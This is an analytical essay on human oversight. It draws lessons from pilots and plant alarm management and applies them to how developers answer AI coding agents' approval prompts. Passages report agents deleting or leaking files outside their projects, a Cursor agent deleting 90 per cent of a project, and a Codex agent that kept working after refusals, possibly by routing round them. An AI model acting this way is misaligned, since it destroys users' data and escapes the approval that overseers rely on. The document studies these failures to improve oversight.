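The Lancaster researchers thought air traffic controllers paid attention to each flight partly because they handled and wrote on its paper strip. If entering a clearance by hand likewise helps pilots pay attention to it, a computer that loads clearances automatically should make pilots worse at noticing a bad one.

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested whether airline pilots in a simulator would detect unacceptable clearances, such as routes through bad weather or to the wrong destination, mixed in with good ones. In some trials the pilot programmed the clearance by hand, and in others the computer loaded it. Pilots were better at detecting unacceptable clearances when the computer loaded them, perhaps because they could think about where the clearance would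 take them instead of typing. They did best when they saw the clearance as a picture rather than reading or hearing it.

Their study was small, and a later result points the other way. Olson reports a 1999 simulator study in which pilots with automatic loading were less likely to notice that an order to "descend" gave a height above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some reacted late or began looking for a fault in the autopilot, because they had lost track of their height.

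These findings are compatible if automatic loading lets pilots pay more attention to the route but gives them one less reason to look at the numbers. Pilots can easily see on a map that a route crosses a thunderstorm, but they need to know the aircraft's height to recognise an impossible descent. So people can miss a wrong goal when recognising it depends on a detail. Hahn and Hansman planted errors only in the clearances, so their study does not show whether a picture would help pilots notice when the computer had carried out a good clearance badly.

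### Errors of one's own

When pilots make errors themselves, the pattern seems to be reversed. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed incident reports and separated slips (good intentions carried out badly) from mistakes (wrong intentions). The reports contained few slips. Alexander infers that pilots usually catch their own slips before they become worth reporting, whereas mistakes mostly needed someone else, often an air traffic controller, to catch them. This inference is tentative because it depends on what pilots chose to report.

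The reversal makes sense. A pilot who means to turn one knob but turns another can compare the result with a precise intention. A pilot who consents to a machine's action may have only a general idea of how the machine should carry it out, and so has less to compare a wrong detail with. A mistaken aim is hard for the person who holds it to notice, but an outsider may see it at once.

An approver sets the agent's task but does not make the agent's choices. She is well placed to notice if the agent misunderstands what she wants, but if she asked for the wrong thing, the agent's request will match her aim and she will probably approve it.

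### Two requests to delete logs

A programmer whose online shop is running out of disk space might ask her agent to free some. The agent proposes to delete the old logs, which record what the shop's software has done. The command would delete exactly those files. But the shop crashed last week, and she needs the logs to find out why. She can see the problem from the words "Delete the old logs", without reading the command, because the aim conflicts with something she already has in mind.

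In another version, she does want the old logs in `/srv/shop/logs` deleted. The agent's description reads "Delete logs older than 30 days", but the command is `find /srv/shop -type f -mtime +30 -delete`. Because the path is missing `/logs`, the command would delete every file in the shop's folder that has not changed for more than 30 days, including the product photos.

To catch this, she has to read the path, remember where the logs are and work out what else the folder contains. The description gives her no reason to do so, because it matches exactly what she wants. Checking afterwards may not help either. If she looks in the logs folder, she will see that the old logs are gone, just as the pilot who looks for the new runway finds it in the computer.

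She has more time than the pilots did, and she can also read the faulty path on the screen, whereas the clearance to change runways did not mention the deleted height limits. Approvers who read commands carefully might therefore catch wrong details more often than the pilots did. They lose this advantage when the command is long or starts a script whose contents the prompt does not display.

A fair test would give approvers some requests with wrong aims and some with wrong paths, with equally serious consequences, and count how many of each they refuse. If they caught both equally often, the pilots' difficulty would seem specific to cockpits rather than a general problem with consent. A later section covers related evidence on how often people reject an agent's plans compared with its commands.

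The fifth prediction is that approvers will catch requests with the wrong aim more often than requests with the right aim but wrong details.

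## How control rooms reduced and redesigned their alarms, 1997 to 2026

The Canadian operators adjusted their alarms each shift to suit the work they were doing. After the Milford Haven explosion of 1994, regulators and companies tried to redesign the alarms of whole plants. They wanted engineers and operators to decide in advance, and write down, which alarms an operator should receive and how to respond to each one.

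### The survey of 1998

The engineers Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed 15 plants and 96 operators, and HSE published the survey in 1998. In *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997), an early paper from the project, they reported significant shortcomings at several plants and practical remedies that had worked at others.

Donald Campbell Brown of BP Oil wrote in a synopsis of the meeting where the surveyors presented this paper that some plants averaged more than one alarm every two minutes. Many alarms were repeats, came from equipment that was out of service, or had little significance. Operators sometimes accepted them "blindly". The surveyors thought that avoidable incidents might be costing each site as much as £1 million a year.

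Plants very rarely had a written response for every alarm, according to the survey, which Foord quotes in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*. The survey named one exception, a nuclear power station. At the other plants, operators had to work out at least some responses while the alarm was sounding.

The survey report opens with an invented accident, based on events that plants had described and one shutdown that the researchers watched. An operator called Reg receives more than 30 alarms a minute for 20 minutes. He keeps silencing the horn and ignores the alarm list while he tries to save the rest of the plant, because the reactor needs his attention more urgently. When things calm down, he skims eight pages of alarms, more than half of them high priority, and misses the one on page five that warns of a high level in a tank.

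### Targets for the number of alarms

In 1999 a British association of equipment users published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems that drew heavily on the survey. Its central rule is that every alarm should have a defined response. Human Factors 101 explains that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can say what the operator should do about it. It might be an alert, which tells the operator about an expected event, such as a vessel reaching the right temperature.

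The guide also has targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) summarises them:

| Condition of the plant | Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Steady | One every five minutes | Manageable |
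| Steady | Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Ten minutes after an upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators will probably abandon the alarm system |
| Ten minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Ten minutes after an upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |

The steady target is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading start to recover, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). If alarms arrive more often than every ten minutes or so, the operator has to leave some unfinished.

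Two later standards, the American ISA 18.2 of 2009 and the international IEC 62682, contain similar targets. They treat alarm management as ongoing work, with regular measurement and a review of every change. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that any alarm system will get worse over time without this work.

EEMUA 191 is stricter about operators' own changes than the Canadian researchers were. Operators should not be able to alter an alarm's set point, but they may set alerts as they like. An operator filling a tank to 60 per cent could therefore set an alert at 60 and leave the alarm at 85, which keeps both the benefit of the Canadian workaround and the tank's original protection.

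Many plants have not met the targets. Nearly 20 years after Milford Haven, Foord described a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them given top priority. A North Sea oil platform had 189 emergency alarms, although the guide recommends about 20 critical ones. By contrast, nuclear submarines had only about 30 alarms, each for a fault that could kill someone or sink the vessel. Thousands of other signals were classed as warnings.

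### One alarm, from cause to decision

Alarm rationalisation means reviewing every alarm in a plant and keeping only those with a defined operator response. A team of operators and engineers does this, usually with a facilitator, and records its reasons.

Suppose the team reaches the high-level alarm on a storage tank of flammable liquid, which goes off at 85 per cent. The likely cause is that someone has left a pump running or closed the outlet. The level rises by one percentage point every two minutes, so if the operator ignores the alarm, the tank will overflow in 30 minutes. The operator should stop the pump from the control room and send someone to check the outlet, which takes about five minutes. The operator has something useful to do and enough time to do it, so the team keeps the alarm.

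The team then ranks the alarm by how bad the consequence is and how soon it would follow. If an automatic cut-off stops the pump at 95 per cent, missing the alarm would probably interrupt a delivery rather than spill the liquid, so the team can give the alarm a lower priority. If a second alarm always goes off at the same time and calls for the same response, the team can delete one of them. If the level rose by five percentage points a minute, the operator would have only three minutes to respond, so the team should lower the set point or ask for an automatic cut-off.

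Companies can reuse such answers for similar alarms. A presentation from BP has a standard record for an alarm that goes off when something blocks a gas detector's light beam. The record lists the consequence of missing the alarm (gas could build up undetected), the response (send a field operator to investigate) and the priority (high). It gives the time available only as "Prompt", which is much less helpful to an operator with five other alarms than a number of minutes would be.

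The Energy Institute describes a high-priority alarm that fails the review badly. It goes off when the temperature in a column drops to 12 degrees Celsius. The instrument is outdoors, so the alarm goes off on cold days, and operators often disable it. The plant's procedure also requires them to run the process below 12 degrees. The team could lower the set point, suppress the alarm in cold weather or delete it, depending on whether some lower temperature would be dangerous.

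Deleting an alarm can also remove information that someone uses. The Energy Institute warns that an experienced operator may treat an apparently redundant alarm as an early sign of a particular fault and go on to check for others. An engineer working from a database could easily miss this, which is a good reason to have operators on the team.

A written response to an alarm can still be a poor one. During the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, the control centre's defined response to a fire alarm began with checking that the alarm was not false. According to Foord, this helped delay the warning to the train driver, and the inquiry recommended removing the step.

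Operators also disagree about which alarms are useful. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, asked experienced operators from one British plant to handle the same simulated faults and rate each alarm on the 1998 survey's five-step scale, which runs from an alarm that required action to a nuisance. For one alarm, two of the 13 operators said it required action and five said it was of little use. Agreement between operators in the two exercises was 0.18 and 0.20, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

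EEMUA 191 had turned this scale into a performance target. Bransby and Jenkinson had called the weights behind the score "fairly arbitrary", but Atkinson found that this warning and a later one were gone by the third edition. The target gained authority because it was reprinted, without new evidence that it worked.

### Hiding alarms that don't apply

Even a well-chosen alarm can be useless at times. A low-pressure alarm on a pump's outlet is important when the pump should be running, but not after someone has switched the pump off. With suppression by plant state, the control system checks whether the pump is running before it sounds the alarm.

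Sizewell B used this method in the 1990s, along with grouping related alarms and letting operators set repeating ones aside. Campbell Brown's synopsis gives an estimated average of about 6,500 alarms a day without these measures. Operators received 730, which is 89 per cent fewer but still five times the target of one every ten minutes. Sizewell's operators were used to a busy alarm list and resisted further cuts.

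Automatic suppression can also address the danger that people silence an alarm by hand and forget to turn it back on. At Drax, an English coal power station, the system suppressed an alarm for 20 minutes if it went off ten times in five minutes. If the alarm started repeating again soon after it came back, the system doubled the suppression time, up to 640 minutes. Suppressed alarms stayed on the list in a different colour so operators could recognise them. But 640 minutes is longer than an eight-hour shift, and a real fault during that time would not have sounded the alarm.

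Suppression reduces the number of alarms but doesn't give operators a view of the whole process. An overview display, which Milford Haven lacked, provides that view by putting related readings side by side, such as the flow into and out of a vessel. Designers can also reserve part of the display for a few important alarms. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, calls these "key alarms" and requires that they stay usable even when the main list is overloaded. If an overview display at Milford Haven had reserved a place for the flare drum alarm, hundreds of later alarms could not have pushed it out of view.

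### Before and after at real plants

*From alarm floods to highly protected status* (Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers), by three Solvay engineers, is one of the fullest accounts of a plant before and after rationalisation. It describes the company's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, which opened in 2015. Before rationalisation, most alarms were labelled "critical" by default, and old alarms filled three or four pages of the list. There were so many nuisance alarms that staff had left the horn off since the plant was commissioned. Equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing.

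Over six months, the plant's staff reviewed about 9,000 alarms and cut the alarm load by 84 per cent. Afterwards, only 10 to 12 alarms were active at any one time. The staff turned the horn back on, and the engineers report that operators now notice equipment failures quickly. The plant also got a lower insurance premium.

The team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, or about 66 hours in total. That is 26 seconds per alarm, so it must have dealt with many alarms in groups. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) estimate in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that a careful review of one critical alarm takes around 15 minutes. Their method has 35 checks, covering whether the operator can notice the alarm, keep it in view, find the cause, plan a response and carry it out. The most frequent alarms are rarely the most important, so a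 team that works only on the most frequent may never examine the alarm that could prevent an explosion.

Alarms fell by 84 per cent, but Solvay did not publish how many alarms operators missed before or after the project. The horn came back at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from having fewer alarms and how much from being able to hear them. The engineers were also describing their own project. Even so, operators who had nearly stopped using the alarm system started using it again, which is probably the most important result.

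Other plants improved less. At the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 1996, suppressing alarms according to the state of the plant reduced them by 18 per cent in one shutdown and 23.5 per cent in another, according to Campbell Brown, who co-wrote BP's paper on the trial. The larger reduction would have left 210 alarms instead of 275 in the last minutes at Milford Haven. A software company reported a far better result for a single heater, where 176 alarms became 14, but it could presumably choose its best example. Snelgar (2015) projected in a student dissertation, *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, that fixing the worst alarms at a coal power station could reduce the alarm rate by 40 per cent.

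### Do fewer alarms make people better at catching the important ones?

When engineers remove useless alarms, the remaining ones arrive less often and a larger share of them are important. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these effects. They asked 45 people to sort alarm messages on a screen into targets and non-targets while comparing pairs of rotated shapes. The messages arrived one, four or eight seconds apart, and 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them were targets.

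People detected targets less well when messages came once a second than at the slower rates, but there was no clear difference between gaps of four and eight seconds. The share of messages that were targets had no detectable effect. This suggests that reducing the number of alarms in a flood helps because it gives people more time. It also suggests that detection may not improve much if a plant goes from one alarm every two minutes to one every four, because both rates are far slower than any in the experiment.

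The result about the share of targets is less secure. Each combination of rate and share had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It was also short, and its participants were not control room operators. They had not experienced months of false alarms, and such long exposure is one of the main reasons to expect useless alarms to do harm.

Earlier simulator studies had also failed to show a clear benefit. Stanton and colleagues describe one from 1989 in which a new display removed 80 per cent of the alarms and coloured the rest by importance. Operators who used it took more actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Stanton and colleagues suspect that operators had relied on the missing alarms to follow what was happening and now had to search for the same information elsewhere. Because the colours changed at the same time, the study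 can't show which change was responsible.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes the most realistic test, held in a full simulator in Norway. Six crews, each with two professional nuclear operators, worked through 16 scenarios. The researchers varied how the system displayed alarms and whether it removed none, about half or about three quarters of them. Every crew detected and handled every fault, and the alarm design made little difference to their performance, understanding or workload.

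The operators nevertheless strongly preferred the greatest reduction, because it made important alarms easier to find. They wanted the system to keep suppressed alarms on a separate list they could open. They also liked alarms with a fixed position on a panel. The researchers concluded that all the designs were reasonably good and that skilled crews had changed how they gathered information to make up for the differences.

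These experiments are good evidence that a shorter alarm list doesn't automatically make people safer. They are weaker evidence that nuisance alarms are harmless, because the nuclear crews knew every session would contain a fault and so had a reason to take alarms seriously. At Solvay, where nuisance alarms came day after day, people had left the horn off.

### Keeping checkers attentive

Most bags at an airport are harmless, and a security screener may go a whole career without seeing a bomb. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally add a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the machine reveals that it was a test; if not, it reports the miss. This gives screeners regular practice and lets their managers measure how many weapons they catch.

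Laboratory research gives a reason to expect this to work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), tested several remedies. Most failed, but short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay careful when targets became rare again.

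This conflicts somewhat with Stanton's finding that the share of targets made no difference. The tasks were different, since someone searching a cluttered picture has to decide when to stop looking, whereas an alarm message is a single line of text. Checking a long command for a hidden mistake is more like the picture search. Dangerous commands are also likely to make up far less than 2 per cent of prompts, the lowest share that Stanton tested.

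Japanese railway workers use a different method, called pointing-and-calling. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows, which is hard to do without looking at it. The Lancaster researchers thought that writing on flight strips helped air traffic controllers in much the same way.

In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, people doing a simple button-pressing task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they neither pointed nor spoke, and 0.38 when they did both, a drop of 84 per cent. Pointing alone or speaking alone helped less. The task was much simpler than judging whether a command is safe, and someone can read a command aloud correctly without understanding it. Pointing-and-calling is therefore best suited to catching slips of attention, such as approving a deletion in the wrong folder.

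### How much safety a person may provide

After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator answering an alarm. This applies even to a well-designed alarm system. Engineers apply the principle by limiting how much risk reduction a company may claim for the operator's response.

Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years if nobody responded to its alarm. If the operator fails to respond one time in ten, the tank will overflow once in 100 years, so the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020) allows a company to claim no more than this under the simpler rules. A company that claims more must meet the stricter standard for safety shutdown systems. EEMUA 191 recommends never claiming a factor above 100 for anything that depends on a person answering an alarm.

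Atkinson points out that safety studies commonly assume, without any real justification, that operators fail one time in ten. The assumption is most doubtful during an alarm flood, because the fault that requires the operator to respond also sets off the alarms that distract them. If the consequences are bad enough, the plant needs something that works without the operator, such as an automatic cut-off or a relief valve.

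The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves an agent's actions. Suppose one action in a thousand would do serious damage and the approver catches nine in ten of these. Someone who reviews 200 actions a week would still approve about one damaging action a year, so a backup or an isolated copy of the project would be worth having even with a very careful approver.

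## How people handle agents' approval prompts, 2025 and 2026

An approver must be very attentive to catch nine in ten dangerous actions. A great many people have answered agents' approval prompts since 2025, and company logs, surveys and interviews now give some idea of how attentive they are.

### Asking first

When OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would request permission before any action of consequence. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes the announcement as an example of a company treating the user as the safety mechanism. Coding agents also relied on user approval. By default, Claude Code asked before running most commands or changing a file until August 2026, when Anthropic began to move individual and team subscribers to auto mode.

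A coding agent on someone's computer usually runs with that person's privileges and can delete whatever they can, so asking for approval was an obvious solution. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six coding agents and found that Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Copilot asked before writing to a file in the project, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not. Most of the six also used a list of patterns, often more than a hundred, to determine which shell commands could run without a prompt. People still received a lot of prompts, because an agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session.

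By early 2026, Anthropic and Cursor were both describing approval fatigue as a problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports it among the company's users. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, report that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies were introducing an automated reviewer at the time, which gave them a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of prompts, but developers with no product to sell have since described the same fatigue to researchers.

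### The figures from Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

According to the August article, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent of users had either turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

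Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had one allowing any command that started an interpreter, such as `python` or `node`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and a two-line Python program can delete a folder, so a rule allowing `python` permits nearly as much as one allowing every command. The article leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these if the percentages are of all users, and about half did if they are only of users with a rule.

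Some of the figures are less alarming than they sound. The 62 per cent includes people who once turned off the prompts for `npm test` as well as people who turned off every prompt. The quarter that began in bypass mode is a share of sessions, not users, so someone who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times. A programmer who wrote an allow rule in January and never deleted it still counts in June, so the share of programmers with such rules can rise without anyone becoming more careless.

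### What an approval rate of 97 per cent means

Approving nearly every request does not by itself show inattention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which should be refused. An approver who reads every request and makes no mistakes will refuse those 30 and approve the other 97 per cent. An approver who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random will also approve 97 per cent, but will stop only about one of the 30 bad requests.

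No one knows how many of Claude Code's requests users should refuse. Anthropic thinks that most prompts are for safe, routine commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers used its models, classified only 0.8 per cent of a sample of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. The share that users should refuse could be higher or lower, because users may not want some reversible actions and may have asked for some irreversible ones. But if bad requests are about as rare as irreversible actions, a perfect approver would approve more than 97 per cent of requests.

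Anthropic infers from the approval rate that many users click reflexively. They may well, but the rate alone is weak evidence. The increase from 93 to 97 per cent is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not say whether it counted the same kinds of users and prompts both times. It is still a little worrying, because users were meanwhile writing rules that removed routine prompts, which should have left riskier requests on average. Attentive users would have refused a larger share of these, unless the agents had become better at choosing what to propose.

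Two other kinds of evidence are more informative about attention. Users reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual actions, so they are evidently willing to refuse. In 2026, experimenters also replaced a harmless request with a dangerous one to see who would notice.

In the logs, some people who stop answering prompts also appear to keep watching the agent. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for new users.

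Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because users without prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Most interruptions were also not clearly about safety. The most common reasons, as classified by Claude, were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Someone who interrupts for these reasons is following the work, but may not be looking for dangerous commands.

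### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report problems with software. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that was not known to have harmed anyone.

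The researchers looked for causes in the AI model, the surrounding software and the user's review, and a report could have several causes. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36 per cent. In 80 of these the agent had acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action; some reports were in both groups. The surrounding software was a contributing cause in 218 reports and the model in 168.

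One of the hard-to-read prompts came from Codex, after a user asked it to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who chose that option to finish this trivial task would also have let Codex use `sed -i` on other files later without asking.

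Short commands can be just as opaque. Zhong and colleagues point out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. If a line in the script copied the user's passwords, reading the command more carefully would not reveal it.

The damage was often serious. Of the reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, 42 per cent involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40 per cent were at least partly permanent.

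Like accident inquiries, these reports show how things go wrong but are poor evidence of how often, because a programmer who refuses a bad command has little reason to write about it. Automatic approval was a factor in 28 per cent of the reports, and Claude Code users ran 20 to 40 per cent of sessions that way. The two figures cover different products and periods, but they are close enough that the reports can't establish whether turning off prompts makes damage more likely. The 31 reports about uninformative prompts are more useful because they describe a problem that even a perfectly attentive approver would have.

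### How developers decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who used agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. The researchers asked what made people approve or refuse agents' requests.

How people handled a request depended a good deal on whether it fit the task. One developer would probably allow an action that made sense for the agent's task and decline one that seemed "very unrelated". In the survey, 67.3 per cent were less likely to allow a request that did not match the task, and 63.6 per cent looked more closely at unexpected requests.

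Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *From Delegation to Action Approval* when they asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or changed more than asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command, perhaps because such commands are rarer.

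These answers support the second prediction, that approvers would judge a request by whether it fits the work they can see. But people also used cruder rules that require no knowledge of the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1 per cent said they would never grant it full administrator access. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the computer's C drive, a request anyone could question without knowing the session's history.

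Judging a command by whether it fits the task can also mislead. Someone setting up a project expects to run `python3 setup.py`, so the command fits even if the script is malicious. The same interviewee once approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. Approvers, like the photocopier's users, can also easily misread what it means when a machine carries on. When the developer refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way round the refusal.

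The prediction also implied that a person working alone who saw only the approval prompt would miss much of what control room staff could use. None of these surveys and interviews tests that. A test would have to show people the same requests with and without the agent's earlier work, or add a second person who could follow that work.

### Tired, familiar or in a hurry

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of people said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. Yet 70.1 per cent said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions, so for some people close attention must mean something less than careful reading.

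The interviewees gave several reasons for reading less. One who did read each request called it "exhausting". Another thought that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after many similar requests.

Deadlines had a more sudden effect. One developer, who had three hours to deliver something, described reading none of the code and shipping it after a test showed that it worked. Busy air traffic controllers dropped lesser aims but kept preventing collisions. The only check this developer kept was whether the program worked, which would not reveal whether the agent had done something harmful along the way.

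Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or hurry rather than a preference. If someone hastily approves forty requests on a bad afternoon, software that learns from past answers could treat those approvals as considered decisions and turn them into a permanent setting.

### Checking before and after

Some developers hardly treated the prompt as the place for oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Their accounts fell into four kinds of oversight work:

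- A priori control means setting limits before the agent starts, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent and dividing the task into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions and reasoning as it works.
- Post hoc review means checking the result, usually by reading the changed code or running tests.

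The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work after it was finished, and they rarely monitored it in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the planning made monitoring seem unnecessary, because small tasks finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards.

Reviewing the results was still hard work, and the developers had found shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. "I don't care what it does in between," said one. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and others skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

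How closely developers checked an agent's work depended on what they were building. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it behaved. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Test results are reasonable evidence about the functions that the tests cover, but not about whether the agent also deleted a backup or read a file of passwords. Reading the finished code has the same limitation, and developers who read it carefully do not seem to compensate by checking approval prompts more closely. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or accessing the internet, without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind without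 close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be chance.

### How closely has anyone watched?

This evidence comes from logs, which do not show whether anyone read a prompt, and from self-reports, which are an unreliable measure of attention.

A few researchers have watched developers directly, in short sessions. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers over video calls while each worked on their own task for about 40 minutes and talked through it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports observations of 13 more, who also brought their own work.

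Park and colleagues observed developers switching between monitoring the agent and doing something else, a state the researchers call "Wait". One would read for a bit, leave, and stop the agent on returning if something seemed badly wrong. Another did other work or watched YouTube. Anyone who comes back to a prompt after such a break has missed part of the session's "history of the day".

The closest thing to an ethnography is Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team there was testing agents on prepared tasks and examining the outputs and logs afterwards. Because the team did not watch the agents continuously, the fieldwork is more informative about auditing agents than about answering their prompts.

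Nobody appears to have published a long ethnography of people approving agents' actions in their everyday work. The sessions that Park and colleagues observed total about 13 hours, compared with more than 200 hours for the first Canadian study of nuclear operators. The developers also knew that a researcher was watching their screens, which probably made them more careful. An observer who stayed for weeks could record whether people were reading, talking or looking at another window when they pressed yes, and what they did when the agent got something wrong.

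### Gradual drift or an early decision

The third prediction was that oversight would erode mainly through settings and habits that become more permissive after each uneventful session. Anthropic found that automatic approval increased gradually with experience, which fits this prediction. But people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start, and those who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the agent.

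Salerno and colleagues avoid this difficulty by surveying people about their own past behaviour. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8 per cent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Watching less closely can be sensible if people had already checked the kinds of action they stopped watching, but the survey does not show whether they had.

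Knowing about incidents does not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably does not make people careless. Those who know more about the risks may recognise and admit their own lapses more readily.

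Not everyone gives up oversight gradually. New users already ran about a fifth of their sessions with full automatic approval, so some people must have turned off the prompts almost at once. Others removed a safeguard for a single task. One Cursor user in the file-damage study by Zhong and colleagues turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The prediction fits many approvers, but more people than it implied began with little oversight or gave it up in one step.

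### Which workarounds help?

The fourth prediction was that approvers would rework the prompt system to suit themselves, improving oversight in some ways and removing it in others. They have certainly reworked it. The nuclear operators' workarounds suggested a rough test, which was whether a change gives people more information or only fewer interruptions. Applied to what approvers do, it gives these results:

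| What people do | More information? | Fewer interruptions? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the files before and after | Yes | No | Wu and colleagues |
| Ask the agent to draw how data moves through its code | Yes | No | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| Have a second agent check the first | Some | No | Salerno and colleagues |
| Rely on passing tests instead of reading the code | Some | No, but less reading | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
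| List folders or commands the agent may not touch | No | No | Salerno and colleagues |
| Run the agent in an isolated environment | No | Often | Salerno and colleagues |
| Allow every command that starts an interpreter | No | Yes | Anthropic |
| Use bypass mode | No | Yes | Anthropic |

Comparing files has the best evidence in its favour. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the changes between versions were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Inspecting changes may keep people alert, or careful people may simply inspect changes and also review risky actions closely. The comparison normally covers only the files in the project, and much of the damage that Zhong and colleagues catalogued happened outside them.

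Forbidden folders and isolated environments do badly on the test because they give the approver no new information. Both can still be excellent precautions, since they limit the harm a wrong answer can do, which is consistent with HSE's advice after Milford Haven.

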